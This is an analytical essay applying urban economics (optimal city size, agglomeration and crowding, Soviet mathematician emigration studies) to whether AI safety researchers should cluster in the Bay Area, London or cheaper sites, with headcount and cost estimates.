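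Because the gap is small, a city loses little by being the wrong size. With Duranton and Puga's exponents, residents of a city twice its best size have 0.2% less to spend after housing and travel than they would at the best size. At ten times the best size, they have 2.7% less. Duranton similarly concludes from the wider literature that moderately oversized or undersized cities do only slightly worse. He also sees some evidence that costs climb steeply beyond a certain size, and a curve fitted to today's cities would not show that in advance.

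### Why cities can miss their best size

Newcomers ignore both the spillover they give to others and the congestion they cause, and the last column of the Henderson table shows the net effect of the two on other workers. A newcomer makes the other workers better off by a total of $1,200 a year in the city of 300,000, but worse off by $10,200 a year in the city of 10 million. The two effects cancel only at a population of 720,000.

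City size also depends on who owns the land. In the table, newcomers share in the land income that a growing city creates. If distant landlords collected it instead, the city would be less attractive to move to, and Duranton and Puga calculate that all cities would be smaller by the same proportion.

Starting a new city is a harder problem, which Duranton calls a coordination failure. Suppose everybody lives in cities of 10 million, where a worker has $39,000 left after commuting. In cities of 720,000, each worker would have $49,400. But a worker can only move to a city that exists. If a thousand people founded a new town, each would have about $35,900, because a town that small has almost no gains from agglomeration. So they stay where they are, and the old city goes on growing. A thousand founders would gain by leaving only after the old city had passed 13 million, about eighteen times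 the best size of 720,000.

A large enough group would not have to wait, because if 100,000 people moved together, each would gain $8,000 at once. Economists in Henderson's tradition often assume that a developer organises such a move and profits from the land. Under that assumption, cities reach the best size and the right number of them appear. Duranton and Puga add that a local government could do the same by admitting people until its residents were as well off as possible. Both solutions work only if every site is equally good.

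### Are large cities too big or too small?

Suppose one site, such as a good harbour, makes workers 10% more productive, while everyone else lives in ordinary cities of 720,000, the best size for those cities. As people move to the harbour, the number of ordinary cities falls, but their size stays the same. The size of the harbour city then depends on who controls entry.

| Who decides | Workers in the harbour city | What each has left |
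|---|---|---|
| Its existing residents, for their own benefit | 900,000 | $55,100 |
| A planner who maximises the country's total | 3.3 million | $53,000 |
| Nobody, so anyone can move in | 6.6 million | $49,400 |

With open entry, people keep arriving until longer journeys have cancelled the harbour city's whole advantage over other cities. The city is then twice as large as it should be. If residents control entry, they stop admitting people at 900,000, and people who would have gained $3,700 a year under the planner stay in ordinary cities. The residents would object to the planner's size, because each of them has about $2,100 less there than at 900,000.

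*The optimal distribution of population across cities* (Albouy, Behrens and colleagues, 2019) reached a general version of this result. In its model, when people are distributed optimally, they think their own city is too large. The largest cities, on the best sites, therefore end up too small, and smaller cities on worse sites end up too large. Older models mostly concluded that cities grow too big, because they gave residents no way to keep others out and often treated all sites as alike.

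Modern American cities do keep people out, mainly through planning rules that limit new homes. The best-known attempt to measure the economic loss, *Housing Constraints and Spatial Misallocation* (Hsieh and Moretti, 2019), estimated that housing restrictions in productive places such as New York and the Bay Area had cut American growth by 36% between 1964 and 2009. In 2021 the economist Bryan Caplan noticed large miscalculations in the paper. Both authors confirmed them, as he recounts in *Hsieh-Moretti on Housing Regulation*, on the blog Bet On It.

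Greaney (2026), in a comment also titled *Housing Constraints and Spatial Misallocation*, raised more serious problems. Hsieh and Moretti had reported that looser rules in three productive cities would raise GDP by 3.7%. When Greaney tried to reproduce this, output fell, and he traced the difference to errors in their code. He also showed that the result depended on the unit in which the model counts people, which should make no difference to a real economic effect. After he fixed this flaw in the model, looser rules raised output, but by about a hundredth of the original figure.

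Hsieh disputed an earlier version of this critique. According to Market Urbanism's *An Autopsy of Hsieh & Moretti (2019)?* (2023), he argued that the choice of unit stops mattering once the model accounts for how the whole economy adjusts. That reply does not address the coding errors. The journal that published the original paper later published Greaney's comment, and the 3.7% figure is unreliable.

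Duranton and Puga get a substantial gain from a different model. Hsieh and Moretti leave out the trade-off between agglomeration and crowding, so in their model every newcomer harms existing residents. In Duranton and Puga's model, residents welcome newcomers up to the size that suits them best, then stop further growth with planning rules that also maximise the value of their homes.

Duranton and Puga then relaxed planning rules in their model for seven large cities where homes at the edge sell for at least $200,000 more than it costs to replace them. These cities gained 18 million people, and New York grew by 38%, from 20 million to 27.6 million. Output per person in the country rose by 7.95%, but consumption per person rose by only 2.16%, because much of the extra output went on housing and travel. Existing New Yorkers' consumption fell by 0.046%, while that of rural residents and people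 who moved to a city rose by 6.55%.

In percentage terms, newcomers gain over a hundred times what each existing New Yorker loses, because consumption per person changes little with city size near its peak. This flatness also explains why the result hardly depends on the elasticities. When Duranton and Puga varied them, the rise in consumption stayed between 2.07% and 2.21%. Most of the benefit comes from moving people to more productive places, and very little from bringing cities closer to their best size.

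The result is therefore only as reliable as the model's account of why some places are more productive. The model assumes that its equations produced the actual pattern of American cities, so a city that is large for its geography counts as productive. It also leaves out sorting. If New York's high output is partly due to who already lives there, 7.6 million more people would gain less from moving in than the model implies. Finally, the model gives every home the same amount of land, so New York can grow only outwards in it. Taller buildings might lower the cost of growth, or at least change it.

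People should stop moving to cities that have grown too large, but slower population growth can have other causes. Musso, Rybski and colleagues (2025), in *Large cities lose their growth advantage as countries urbanize*, found that between 1975 and 2025, cities of more than a million people outgrew the national average by about 7% in less urbanised countries but grew at the average rate in more urbanised ones. This could mean that costs have caught up with gains. It could also reflect a shrinking supply of people leaving the countryside, or growth that has shifted to the suburbs, and Musso and colleagues do not claim to separate these causes. Duranton and Puga's model also predicts equal growth rates in a country whose largest cities are too small because their residents keep others out.

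## Can a research field become crowded inside its own hub?

Since a small field hardly affects its city's rents or traffic, any crowding it causes must come from competition for other things, such as unsolved problems, jobs, supervisors and staff. Most of this competition seems to be among everyone in the field, wherever they live. When Soviet mathematicians emigrated in the 1990s, the effects were clearest for people who worked on the same topics, and weaker and less consistent for people in the same department. Competition for staff is more likely to be local.

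### Duplicated work

Two teams that solve the same problem independently produce one solution between them. Growth economists call this "stepping on toes", and many of them, following Charles Jones's work in the 1990s, allow for it with an exponent λ on the number of researchers N:

new ideas per year = c·N^λ

Here c stands for everything else that affects discovery. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers find twice as many ideas. If λ is below 1, they find less than twice as many, because more of their work overlaps. The values of λ below 1 in this table are illustrations, not measurements.

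| λ | Ideas after the number of researchers doubles | Change in ideas per researcher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 times as many | None |
| 0.75 | 1.68 times as many | −16% |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times as many | −29% |

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) is the best-known evidence on falling research productivity, but it does not measure λ. It divided American productivity growth by the number of researchers that the country's research spending could hire. Since the 1930s, that number had risen 23-fold and growth per researcher had fallen by a factor of 41. Doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

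Duplication can explain only a small part of this. With λ at 0.75, a 23-fold rise in researchers would reduce ideas per researcher by a factor of 2.2, so most of the 41-fold decline has other causes. Bloom and colleagues attribute it to ideas becoming harder to find as research progresses. This affects a field everywhere, since a researcher in a cheap city faces the same remaining problems as one in the hub.

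Field-wide duplication lowers the value of another researcher without changing where that researcher should go. If the clusters of 100 and 1,000 in the earlier example make up the whole field and λ is 0.75, a newcomer to either cluster lowers everybody's output by 0.25/1,100, or about 0.023%. This loss totals 2.90 units a year across the field. The newcomer's contribution falls from 10.70 to 7.80 units in the small cluster and from 12.57 to 9.67 in the large one. The gap is still 1.87 units, so the hub is worth the same extra cost as before.

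If people duplicated only their neighbours' work, with the same λ, output per person would be about 34% lower in the cluster of 1,000 than in the cluster of 100, even after the gains from proximity. The patent studies found no such drop. Their elasticities already reflect any local duplication that prevents inventors from getting a patent, so a funder who uses an elasticity of 0.03 and then subtracts a further penalty for local duplication would count some of that duplication twice.

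### Do distant researchers choose different problems?

Patent records suggest that inventors who live near each other tend to arrive at the same ideas. Until 2013, the United States gave a patent to whoever had invented first. When independent parties claimed the same invention at nearly the same time, the patent office held a proceeding called an interference to decide who had invented it first. *The Paper Trail of Knowledge Spillovers* (Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds, 2020) compares pairs of rival inventors from interferences that ended between 1998 and 2014 with control pairs who had applied for patents in the same class of technology within 180 days of each other. The rivals were 1.4 to 4.0 times as likely to live in the same local area.

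Ganguli and colleagues interpret this as evidence that knowledge spreads locally, especially knowledge that people rarely write down. The same knowledge apparently leads neighbours to the same invention, so some duplication comes with the benefits of a hub. But a high ratio does not mean that most duplication is local. If 5% of control pairs lived in the same area and identical inventors did so at four times that rate, 80% of identical inventions would still come from people in different areas. The data also leave out rivals who heard about each other's work and divided up the problem, because they never filed competing claims.

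Great enough distance can lead people to different problems. The Soviet Union restricted its mathematicians' travel, letters and foreign publications for decades, and they developed their own specialities. Borjas and Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, found that in the late 1980s Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers for every American one on integral equations, but only 0.06 in statistics. When contact resumed, Persi Diaconis of Harvard asked a Soviet visitor about a problem that had stumped him for 20 years. Nobody he had asked in America could help, but Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems.

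The same is unlikely at a second AI safety site whose staff read the same papers and join the same video calls. Soviet mathematicians also had good reasons to avoid some subjects, since work on statistics could mean manipulating politically sensitive data.

Isolation also caused duplication, even when results had been published. In January 1962 NASA announced that one of its satellites had discovered a new radiation belt. Soviet rockets had found the same belt in 1959, and English translations of the Soviet reports had appeared in 1960 and 1961.

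Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2018), in *Patent Publication and Technology Spillovers*, found that, on average, publishing patents spreads knowledge to other inventors and reduces the overlap between their technologies. Much of the coordination that a hub provides may therefore be available to anyone who reads papers and patents. But these describe finished work, and a team choosing a project wants to know what others have just started. Neighbours probably hear that sooner, but a field could get much of the benefit by publishing its plans.

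### What happened when Soviet mathematicians arrived

A field can also become crowded because it has a limited number of jobs. Borjas and Doran identified 12,224 mathematicians who had worked in the Soviet Union. Of these, 1,051 later emigrated, including 336 who moved to the United States. From 1992 to 2008, those 336 published an average of 27 papers each, compared with 7 for the 29,392 Americans already active.

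Hardly anyone had expected the Soviet Union to collapse, so American mathematicians had not chosen their subjects with Soviet rivals in mind. Borjas and Doran calculated how closely each American's mix of subjects before 1990 matched the Soviet mix. They compared people's output before and after 1992, with a separate baseline for each person and each year. If newcomers helped those who shared their interests, the Americans with the most Soviet-like mix should have gained most.

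American mathematicians who worked in the same fields as the Soviets published less. One whose mix of fields correlated perfectly with the Soviet mix published 0.13 fewer papers a year than one whose mix was uncorrelated, or about 2.2 fewer over 17 years. Borjas and Doran call this a fall of around a third, but few Americans had a mix that close to the Soviet one. The average thesis adviser in their data had a correlation of 0.09, which implies a loss of about 0.2 papers, or 3%. The quarter of mathematicians whose fields overlapped most with the Soviets' also wrote about 18% fewer papers in the top tenth by citations. Those who wrote papers with an émigré avoided this kind of loss but did not gain.

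Younger people were hurt most. Among Americans with less than ten years' experience, perfect overlap roughly tripled the rate at which people stopped publishing for good. Americans who began publishing after 1980 were also about 10 percentage points more likely to move if their department hired an émigré, but their older colleagues were not.

Soviet émigrés did not measurably increase the total output of American mathematics. Borjas and Doran used past careers to predict that American mathematicians would publish 9,482 papers a year between 1992 and 1999. The Americans published 8,875, and the émigrés added 371, for a total of 9,245. A second method, which covered the years up to 2008, put the total 284 papers a year above the prediction. Neither difference was statistically distinguishable from zero.

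Borjas and Doran favour the explanation that the number of jobs barely changed. Mathematics departments that awarded doctorates employed 6,008 full-time faculty with doctorates in 1990–91 and 6,147 four years later. Harvard's president and the head of its mathematics department asked 54 foundations for money to help Soviet mathematicians settle in, and all refused. Limited journal space could also hold down the number of papers even if people were proving more theorems. Citations, including those to the émigrés' papers, rose slightly after the influx, but not significantly.

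The number of jobs in AI safety has grown. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimated that the field grew from about 400 full-time staff in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025, of whom about 600 did technical research. Commenters pointed out that the method counts people at organisations known for AI safety, so it misses many academics and Chinese groups and overstates some policy institutes. Even with large errors, the estimate implies much faster growth than 2% in four years.

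Funding is still limited in any one year. If a grant pays for one researcher, and the winner produces 12 units of work where the runner-up would have produced 10, the field gains 2 units from the winner's application. If funders choose among applicants from everywhere, the gain is the same whichever city the winner lives in. The competition becomes local when the scarce item is a desk in a particular office or a post that one university controls.

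### Crowded topics and crowded departments

In *Which Peers Matter?* (2015), Borjas and Doran studied the mathematicians who stayed behind and compared different kinds of closeness. For each one, they counted the emigrants among peers who worked on the same topics, peers at the same institution and past co-authors. The best mathematicians were the most likely to leave, which would distort a simple comparison. Borjas and Doran therefore predicted departures from the share of peers with Jewish surnames, because Jewish mathematicians had faced discrimination and could easily settle in Israel.

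When 10% of the people working on a mathematician's topics left, that mathematician's output rose by about 0.06 papers a year, or 7%. The result also held for papers in about forty leading journals, so the increase didn't come only from extra space in Soviet ones. When colleagues at the same institution left, those who remained were more likely to publish something in a given year, but the number of papers they wrote didn't clearly change, and there was no effect on their papers in leading journals.

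Losing co-authors did no harm on average, but for the 5% of people with the best co-authors, output fell by 8% for every 10% of those co-authors who left.

These figures are all net effects. Losing a colleague removes both a source of ideas and a competitor for resources, so a figure near zero could mean that the two effects cancelled out. Conditions in Russian universities in the 1990s were also unusually bad. Still, the pattern suggests that moving some of a field's researchers to another city would do little to relieve crowding if they kept working on the same problems.

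*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists about 120 people in ten groups working on interpretability, which is research into the internal workings of AI models. It lists another 100 in three groups that test models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. Such crowding might occur in either area. A new researcher adds to the competition for problems and attention there, whatever city they work in, so a funder worried about duplication should look at a researcher's topic before their location.

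Borjas and Doran's 2012 comparison of the ten countries with the most mathematicians found larger losses where more émigrés had settled, which suggests that mathematicians compete for jobs within a country. Losses were also larger where mathematicians published in internationally shared journals, which suggests that they also compete regardless of distance. Ten countries are too few to show which kind of competition mattered more.

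### Do mentor shortages argue for a second site?

Training is harder to do at a distance than reading, and a fast-growing field needs a lot of training. If the field had about 300 technical staff in 2022 and 600 in 2025, as the counts suggest, at least half of the 2025 posts were created after 2022. Some of the people hired were experienced researchers from other fields, but many probably needed supervision. More than half of the technical groups on the list had five people or fewer, and a group that small can supervise only a few newcomers without slowing its own work.

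Mentors generally matter more than colleagues. Borjas and Doran summarise two studies by Fabian Waldinger of the scientists who left Nazi Germany, which found that doctoral students who lost an outstanding supervisor did worse, while professors who lost outstanding colleagues did not. In the American mathematics data, students with an émigré supervisor published 0.2 to 0.3 more papers a year than other students. Part of that difference may reflect strong students choosing strong supervisors.

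A shortage of mentors is a reason to open a second site in a city with qualified people who will not move, but a reason against opening one that would take its mentors from the hub. Suppose a hub has 20 mentors who can each take two newcomers, for a total of 40 places. If ten of the mentors move to a new site, there are still 40 places, but each site covers fewer topics than the hub did, and a newcomer whose mentor quits has fewer people to turn to. If the new site instead recruits ten experienced researchers who already live nearby and supervise nobody, there are 60 places.

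Training programmes often quote their number of applicants per place, but this ratio cannot show whether a hub is crowded. People apply to several programmes at once. If 1,000 people each apply to the same four programmes, and each programme has 50 places, every programme has 20 applicants per place, although there are only five people for each place overall. The ratio would also probably be high whether the field lacked money, mentors or desks. The case for a second site would be stronger if many good applicants had turned down the hub because of its cost or because they could not get a visa.

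### Losing staff to richer neighbours

Combes and Duranton (2006), in *Labor Pooling, Labor Poaching, and Spatial Clustering*, model two rival firms deciding whether to settle in the same labour market. If they do, each can hire people who bring useful knowledge from the other, which lowers its costs. But each also loses some of its key staff and has to pay the rest more to stay.

In the model, sharing a labour market is always efficient, but firms do not generally choose it. Much of what a firm loses by sharing benefits others, because workers earn higher pay and take useful knowledge to their new employers. A firm that counts only its own losses may therefore stay away from a place where both firms together would produce more.

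Rival firms can hire staff from each other, but a non-profit research group usually cannot match the pay of an AI company competing for the same people. Suppose a group has $1.5 million a year for salaries and employs ten researchers at $150,000 each. If nearby companies offer $250,000 and the group has to match them, it can afford only six. The extra pay is a transfer to the researchers, just as higher rent is a transfer to landlords, but the group still does less research.

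How much the field loses depends on what the other four do next. If they join a company's safety team, the field has as many researchers as before, though fewer of them are independent of the companies they study. If they work on making AI models more capable, the field loses them. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counted 90 technical safety staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, about 15% of its total for technical safety staff.

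Distance gives a group some protection against companies hiring away its researchers. A researcher who already lives in San Francisco can accept a company's offer without moving. Someone in an American city with typical rents would have to move and, at the median rents given earlier, pay about $34,600 more a year for a one-bedroom flat. If tax takes 35% of each extra dollar, covering that rent uses up about $53,000 of the raise. An offer of $100,000 more is therefore worth less than half as much to that person as to the San Franciscan. The protection ends if the company opens an office nearby or allows remote work.

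A group in the hub can also recruit people who are tired of working for nearby companies, and the larger pool of candidates makes a good fit more likely. These benefits may be modest. Andini, de Blasio and colleagues found signs that denser labour markets match people to jobs better and help them learn at work, but the gains they measured were small, and they thought these gains were unlikely to explain much of the advantage of working in a large cluster. A research group that pays more to keep its staff in the Bay Area is therefore unlikely to make up the extra cost through better recruitment alone.

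## Where do AI safety researchers work, and what does a place in each hub cost?

Probably 45% to 65% of technical AI safety researchers work in the San Francisco Bay Area, and London has the next-largest cluster. These shares are estimates from lists of organisations, because nobody appears to have published a census by city. Employing a researcher in the Bay Area costs roughly 5% to 35% more than employing the same person in an American city with typical rents. The cost difference between the Bay Area and London is smaller and harder to estimate.

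### How many people work in the field?

The 2025 count of about 1,100 full-time workers combines 620 people at 68 active technical organisations with 489 people at 45 organisations that work on policy, governance and advocacy. The author found the organisations with web searches and an AI research tool, then estimated each one's staff from its website.

Some entries are too low and others too high. The list has 10 people at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, but a staff member there estimated 18. It has 25 at a Cambridge institute, but one of the institute's researchers said that perhaps a quarter of its work is about the governance of very advanced AI. Apart Research appears twice, with 10 people in one entry and 40 in the other, so the technical total is probably at least 10 too high.

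The technical list may miss most of the safety staff inside AI companies. It has 85 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and none at xAI. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, Olson (March 2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, estimated that about 373 of the more than 11,000 people at those four companies, or 3.4%, were safety staff. About 200 of them were at OpenAI, where the 2025 list has 15.

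A year of hiring cannot explain a gap that large. The two counts must use different definitions of safety work, and Mentat complains that Olson's is unclear. If hers is the better one, the technical field has about 900 people. The wiki page *Safety Research & Resources* cites a much broader estimate from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that "several thousand people" work on major AI risks.

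These figures exclude people in training programmes. According to a 2026 forecast, 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete AI safety research fellowships this year. If each fellowship were full-time and lasted three months, fellows would do about 560 person-years of work, half as much as the whole full-time field did in 2025.

### The split between cities

The 2025 lists do not give locations, but most of the organisations have a well-known headquarters. Counting all of an employer's staff at its headquarters gives a rough geographic split.

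| | Bay Area | London | Elsewhere or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff (620) | 275 (44%) | 120 (19%) | 225 (36%) |
| Policy, governance and advocacy (489) | 65 (13%) | 110 (22%) | 314 (64%) |
| Both (1,109) | 340 (31%) | 230 (21%) | 539 (49%) |

The staff numbers are one person's estimates, and the locations are simplified. Google DeepMind is counted in London and Anthropic in San Francisco, though each has staff in both places. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), with 40 people, is also counted in London, although it began in Oxford and describes its London office as new.

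The Bay Area employers with the most people on the technical list are Anthropic with 40, METR, which tests what AI models can do without human help, with 31, and the interpretability company Goodfire with 29. In London they are the British government's AI Security Institute with 50, Google DeepMind with 30, and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in models, with 19. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* confirms that METR is in Berkeley and Apollo in London.

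Olson's higher count of company staff raises the Bay Area's share. If OpenAI's 200 and xAI's two or three all work in the Bay Area, and the other 170 or so, at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, all work in London, the Bay Area has 47% of technical staff and London has 29%. If those 170 all work in the Bay Area instead, the shares are 65% and 10%. Neither extreme is realistic, but they show how much the shares depend on where two companies put their safety teams.

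Even the lowest figure makes AI safety unusually concentrated. Moretti found that 26% of American computer-science inventors were in the Bay Area, but that is a share of a national total, while the AI safety lists cover the whole world. The policy half of the field is much more spread out because it locates near governments. The European Union's AI Office in Brussels has 50 people on that list, and GovAI plans a larger presence in Washington.

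Government budgets are a poor guide to staff numbers. The British institute spends about £66 million a year, according to Mint's *AI oversight*, compared with $10 million for its American equivalent. The 2025 lists include 75 people at the British institute, which would mean £880,000 per person. It either employs many more people or spends most of its money on computing, contracts and grants.

### Shared offices

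Much of the Bay Area hub meets in a few buildings. Constellation, a non-profit research centre in Berkeley, hosts more than 200 people a week from dozens of organisations, and hundreds more make shorter visits each year. An earlier Constellation job advert, *Operations Coordinator*, gave a weekly figure of over 100. Adding these numbers to the lists above would count many people twice, because they already appear there under their employers. The centre also supports three fellowships, including those of Anthropic and OpenAI.

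The bay separates Berkeley from San Francisco. In *Fundraising for Mox*, Austin recalls being stuck in traffic on the Bay Bridge and wondering why all the AI safety hubs were in Berkeley when so much important AI work happens in San Francisco. Leaders at Constellation and two other Berkeley centres had no good answer. Austin then opened Mox, a shared office in San Francisco that started with more than 40 members. If the Beijing subway results carry over, the slow crossing prevents some collaborations within the hub.

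London has a similar shared centre, the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), which opened in September 2023. At its launch, LISA said it housed Apollo Research, several training programmes and independent researchers. *UK seeks AI sovereignty while US tech companies expand in London* (Shehadi, 2026) reports that Anthropic plans offices in the city for 800 employees and that OpenAI plans to double its staff there from 200. Few of those people will work on safety. If Anthropic's London office matched the 3.4% safety share across the four companies, its 800 employees would include about 27 safety staff.

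Toronto is a smaller and probably cheaper site. Trajectory Labs, a non-profit, has run an office there since January 2025, with desks for more than 30 people in AI safety and related work. The Canadian government's AI safety programme also pays for research outside the main hubs. Four Canadian projects will receive up to $165,000 a year each (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*).

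### Where the papers come from

The dedicated organisations produce a small share of the conference papers on AI safety. A 2026 analysis used a language model to classify the 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences from 2019 to 2026, based on their titles and abstracts. It classified 2,328 of them (4.2%) as AI safety papers. The yearly share rose from 0.3% to 8.3%.

The analysts then searched the papers for the names of known safety organisations, training programmes and funders. In 2019, five of nine safety papers had a connection to at least one of them. In 2026, with one of the three conferences still to come, 150 of 954 did, or 16%. The analysts think their search missed about a tenth of the connections, but including those would raise the 2026 share only to 17%.

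This suggests that a count of staff at dedicated organisations misses most of the people who write safety papers, many of whom work at universities far from either hub. Someone deciding where to place a researcher may therefore underestimate the number of potential colleagues in cities that barely appear in the 2025 lists. The Bay Area's share of the papers could still exceed 16%, because the other 804 include work by university researchers at Stanford and Berkeley.

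The analysis also counts a lot of research that funders of AI safety might not regard as part of the field, and leaves out much of what they would. It could not score each paper's relevance to severe risks. It found only nine papers on AI control, which is research on preventing harm from AI systems that may be untrustworthy, although Redwood Research has a whole team on the subject in Berkeley. It also excludes preprints, reports and blog posts, which organisations in the hub publish a lot.

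Different ways of crediting a paper change which organisations lead:

| Credited as | Safety papers, 2019–2026 |
|---|---|
| Lead organisation | MATS 48, Mila 46, Google DeepMind 42 |
| Any author's employer | Google DeepMind 107, OpenAI 74, Anthropic 51 |

MATS is a training programme with sites in Berkeley and London, and Mila is a research institute in Montreal. The analysts credited papers leniently to non-profit and academic bodies, which raised Mila's total. Even so, Montreal has hardly any dedicated safety organisations and had almost as many lead papers as the home city of any other institution.

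Older data also show a wide spread. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The state of global AI safety research* covers about 30,000 articles from 2017 to 2022 and defines safety broadly enough to include algorithmic fairness and gender bias.

| Authors from | Share of all articles | Share of the most-cited tenth |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 40% | 58% |
| China | 12% | 20% |
| Europe | 19% | 15% |

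Articles with Chinese authors were slightly more likely to be highly cited than those with American authors. Chinese authors contributed to 12% of all articles and 20% of highly cited ones, compared with 40% and 58% for American authors. This may be because ETO left out articles without an English title or abstract, which probably removed many minor Chinese ones. Carnegie Mellon in Pittsburgh, MIT near Boston and Stanford in the Bay Area were among the largest producers of articles, and Google produced the most highly cited ones. The American lead therefore extends beyond the Bay Area, though ETO's data do not show how much of it comes from each city.

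### What a fellowship costs in Berkeley and London

Training programmes allow the clearest comparison of costs, because MATS offers the same package in both cities. MATS will pay fellows in its early 2027 cohort a stipend of $6,400 a month, up from $5,000 for the autumn 2026 cohort. Fellows on technical tracks also get up to $16,000 a month for computing time to train and run AI models, and the others get up to $8,000. MATS also pays for housing, meals and travel.

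Housing is therefore the main cost that can differ between the two sites. At the medians given earlier, a one-bedroom flat costs $2,120 a month in Oakland, which borders Berkeley, and $4,410 in San Francisco. Including $8,000 of compute, a fellow costs $16,520 a month at Oakland rents and $18,810 at San Francisco rents, before meals and travel. If London rents are between the Oakland and San Francisco figures, the Bay Area could cost anything from 12% less than London to 14% more. MATS can house Berkeley fellows near the office without paying San Francisco rents.

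Compute also makes location matter less. A listing for the *Astra Fellowship*, a five-month programme at Constellation, gives a stipend of $8,400 a month and a research budget of about $15,000 a month. The research budget is nearly two-thirds of the total and pays for things that cost the same anywhere. Location matters more for a theorist who needs only a desk and a whiteboard, because rent and salary make up almost the whole cost.

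### Salaries and desks

Salaries for permanent staff are harder to compare. Constellation has advertised one job at $130,000 to $200,000 and another, *Talent Mobilization Program Manager* in Berkeley, at $105,000 to $133,000. Programme staff may earn less than experienced researchers, and much less than the best-paid company staff. According to Fortune, OpenAI offered $550,000 for a "head of preparedness" to work on severe risks from its models.

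Office space is a minor cost by comparison. Mox charges $800 a month, or $9,600 a year, for each person in a private office in San Francisco. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, gave Trajectory Labs in Toronto about $250,000 for office space and events. Divided among 30 people, that is $8,300 a year each if the grant covers the full cost for one year, and half as much if it covers two.

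Running a research centre costs far more than providing desks. LISA expected to need $3.7 million for a year, enough for about 385 places at Mox's price. It received about $1.65 million in March 2025, according to Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI* (2025). Neither total can be converted into the price of a London desk, because LISA's plan also included workshops, visiting speakers and training programmes.

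The table shows how rent changes the cost of a salaried researcher. It starts with a salary of $165,000, the middle of Constellation's higher range, for someone who works in Berkeley and lives in Oakland. It then adjusts the salary so that the researcher has the same amount left after tax and rent in each place, assuming as before that tax takes 35% of each extra dollar. For the cheaper city, it uses the Toronto office cost.

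| Yearly cost | Living in San Francisco | Living in Oakland | City with typical American rents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent on a one-bedroom flat | $52,900 | $25,400 | $18,300 |
| Salary | $207,300 | $165,000 | $154,000 |
| Office | $9,600 | $9,600 | $8,300 |
| Salary and office | $216,900 | $174,600 | $162,300 |
| With $96,000 of compute | $312,900 | $270,600 | $258,300 |

A researcher living in Oakland costs 8% more than one in the cheaper city, and one living in San Francisco costs 34% more. Including compute reduces these differences to 5% and 21%. San Francisco rents therefore overstate the cost of joining a hub whose shared offices are mostly in Berkeley.

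The table leaves out pensions, health insurance and administration, which would change the ratios if they differ between places. It also assumes that employers set salaries according to employees' rent, but in practice they have to match other employers' offers. If a Bay Area non-profit has to pay $250,000 to keep someone a group elsewhere could keep for $150,000, as in the earlier example, salary and office together cost about 64% more in the Bay Area.

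### Who can take a place?

Some researchers cannot work in the Bay Area because they cannot get an American visa. MATS pays for a J-1 exchange visitor visa for fellows who need one. In the summer of 2026 it expected most fellows to work in Berkeley but offered London as a fallback for those who could not get a visa, according to *MATS Summer 2026 Fellow*. Without the London option, those fellows would probably have had no place at all.

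Permanent jobs are more difficult, because employers often need an H-1B, the main American visa for skilled workers. *AI Talent Concentration*, a wiki page, lists a new $100,000 fee for these visas as a serious obstacle for start-ups, and adds that courts or a later government may overturn it. The page is weak evidence, and the rule could have changed since. If an employer has to pay the fee and spreads it over a three-year visa, it adds about $33,000 a year, or 19%, to the salary and office cost of the Berkeley researcher who lives in Oakland. The same fee would apply in a cheaper American city, but not in Toronto or London.

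### Cost ratios

Each ratio below is the yearly cost of a researcher in one place divided by the cost of a similar researcher in the other, excluding visa fees. In the rows for London staff, we assume the same office cost as in the Bay Area and a salary either equal to Berkeley's $165,000 or a quarter lower.

| Pair | Who | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Bay Area to London | Fellows on the same stipend, with compute | 0.9–1.15 |
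| Bay Area to London | Salaried staff living in Oakland, no compute | 1.0–1.3 |
| Bay Area to a city with typical American rents | Salaried staff, with or without compute | 1.05–1.35 |
| Bay Area to a city with typical American rents | Salaried staff, if the Bay Area employer has to match company offers | About 1.6 |
| London to a city with typical American rents | Salaried staff, no compute | 0.8–1.1 |

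## Does one more AI safety researcher add less in the Bay Area than elsewhere?

Leaving costs aside, one more researcher probably doesn't add less in the Bay Area than elsewhere. At the elasticity of 0.03 suggested earlier for a typical researcher, one more person there adds about 8% more than the same person would at a site of 30 people. That gain roughly offsets the higher cost of a researcher who lives in Oakland, but less than a quarter of the premium for one who lives in San Francisco. Both comparisons assume that the person would go to either place, and for many experienced people, whether that is true matters more than the elasticity.

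### How much more would a researcher produce in the Bay Area?

Under the earlier formula, in which each person in a cluster of n people produces A·n^ε, a researcher in a hub with the same A and ε as a smaller site produces

(size of hub / size of smaller site)^ε

times as much. A newcomer also creates a spillover, but this raises the newcomer's contribution by the same percentage in both places, so the ratio doesn't change.

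The lists in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* include roughly 340 people in the Bay Area and 230 in London, if each person is counted where their employer is headquartered. Trajectory Labs in Toronto, with about 30 desks, is an example of a small site.

| Elasticity | Extra output per researcher, Bay Area over London | Extra output per researcher, Bay Area over a site of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None |
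| 0.02 | 0.8% | 5% |
| 0.03 | 1.2% | 8% |
| 0.07 | 2.8% | 19% |
| 0.143 | 5.7% | 42% |

Errors in the counts have little effect on the gain because it depends on the logarithm of the size ratio. With 400 people in the Bay Area and an exponent of 0.07, the gain over the small site would be 20%. Olson's higher count of company safety staff could put the Bay Area at about 660, which would raise the gain to only 24%.

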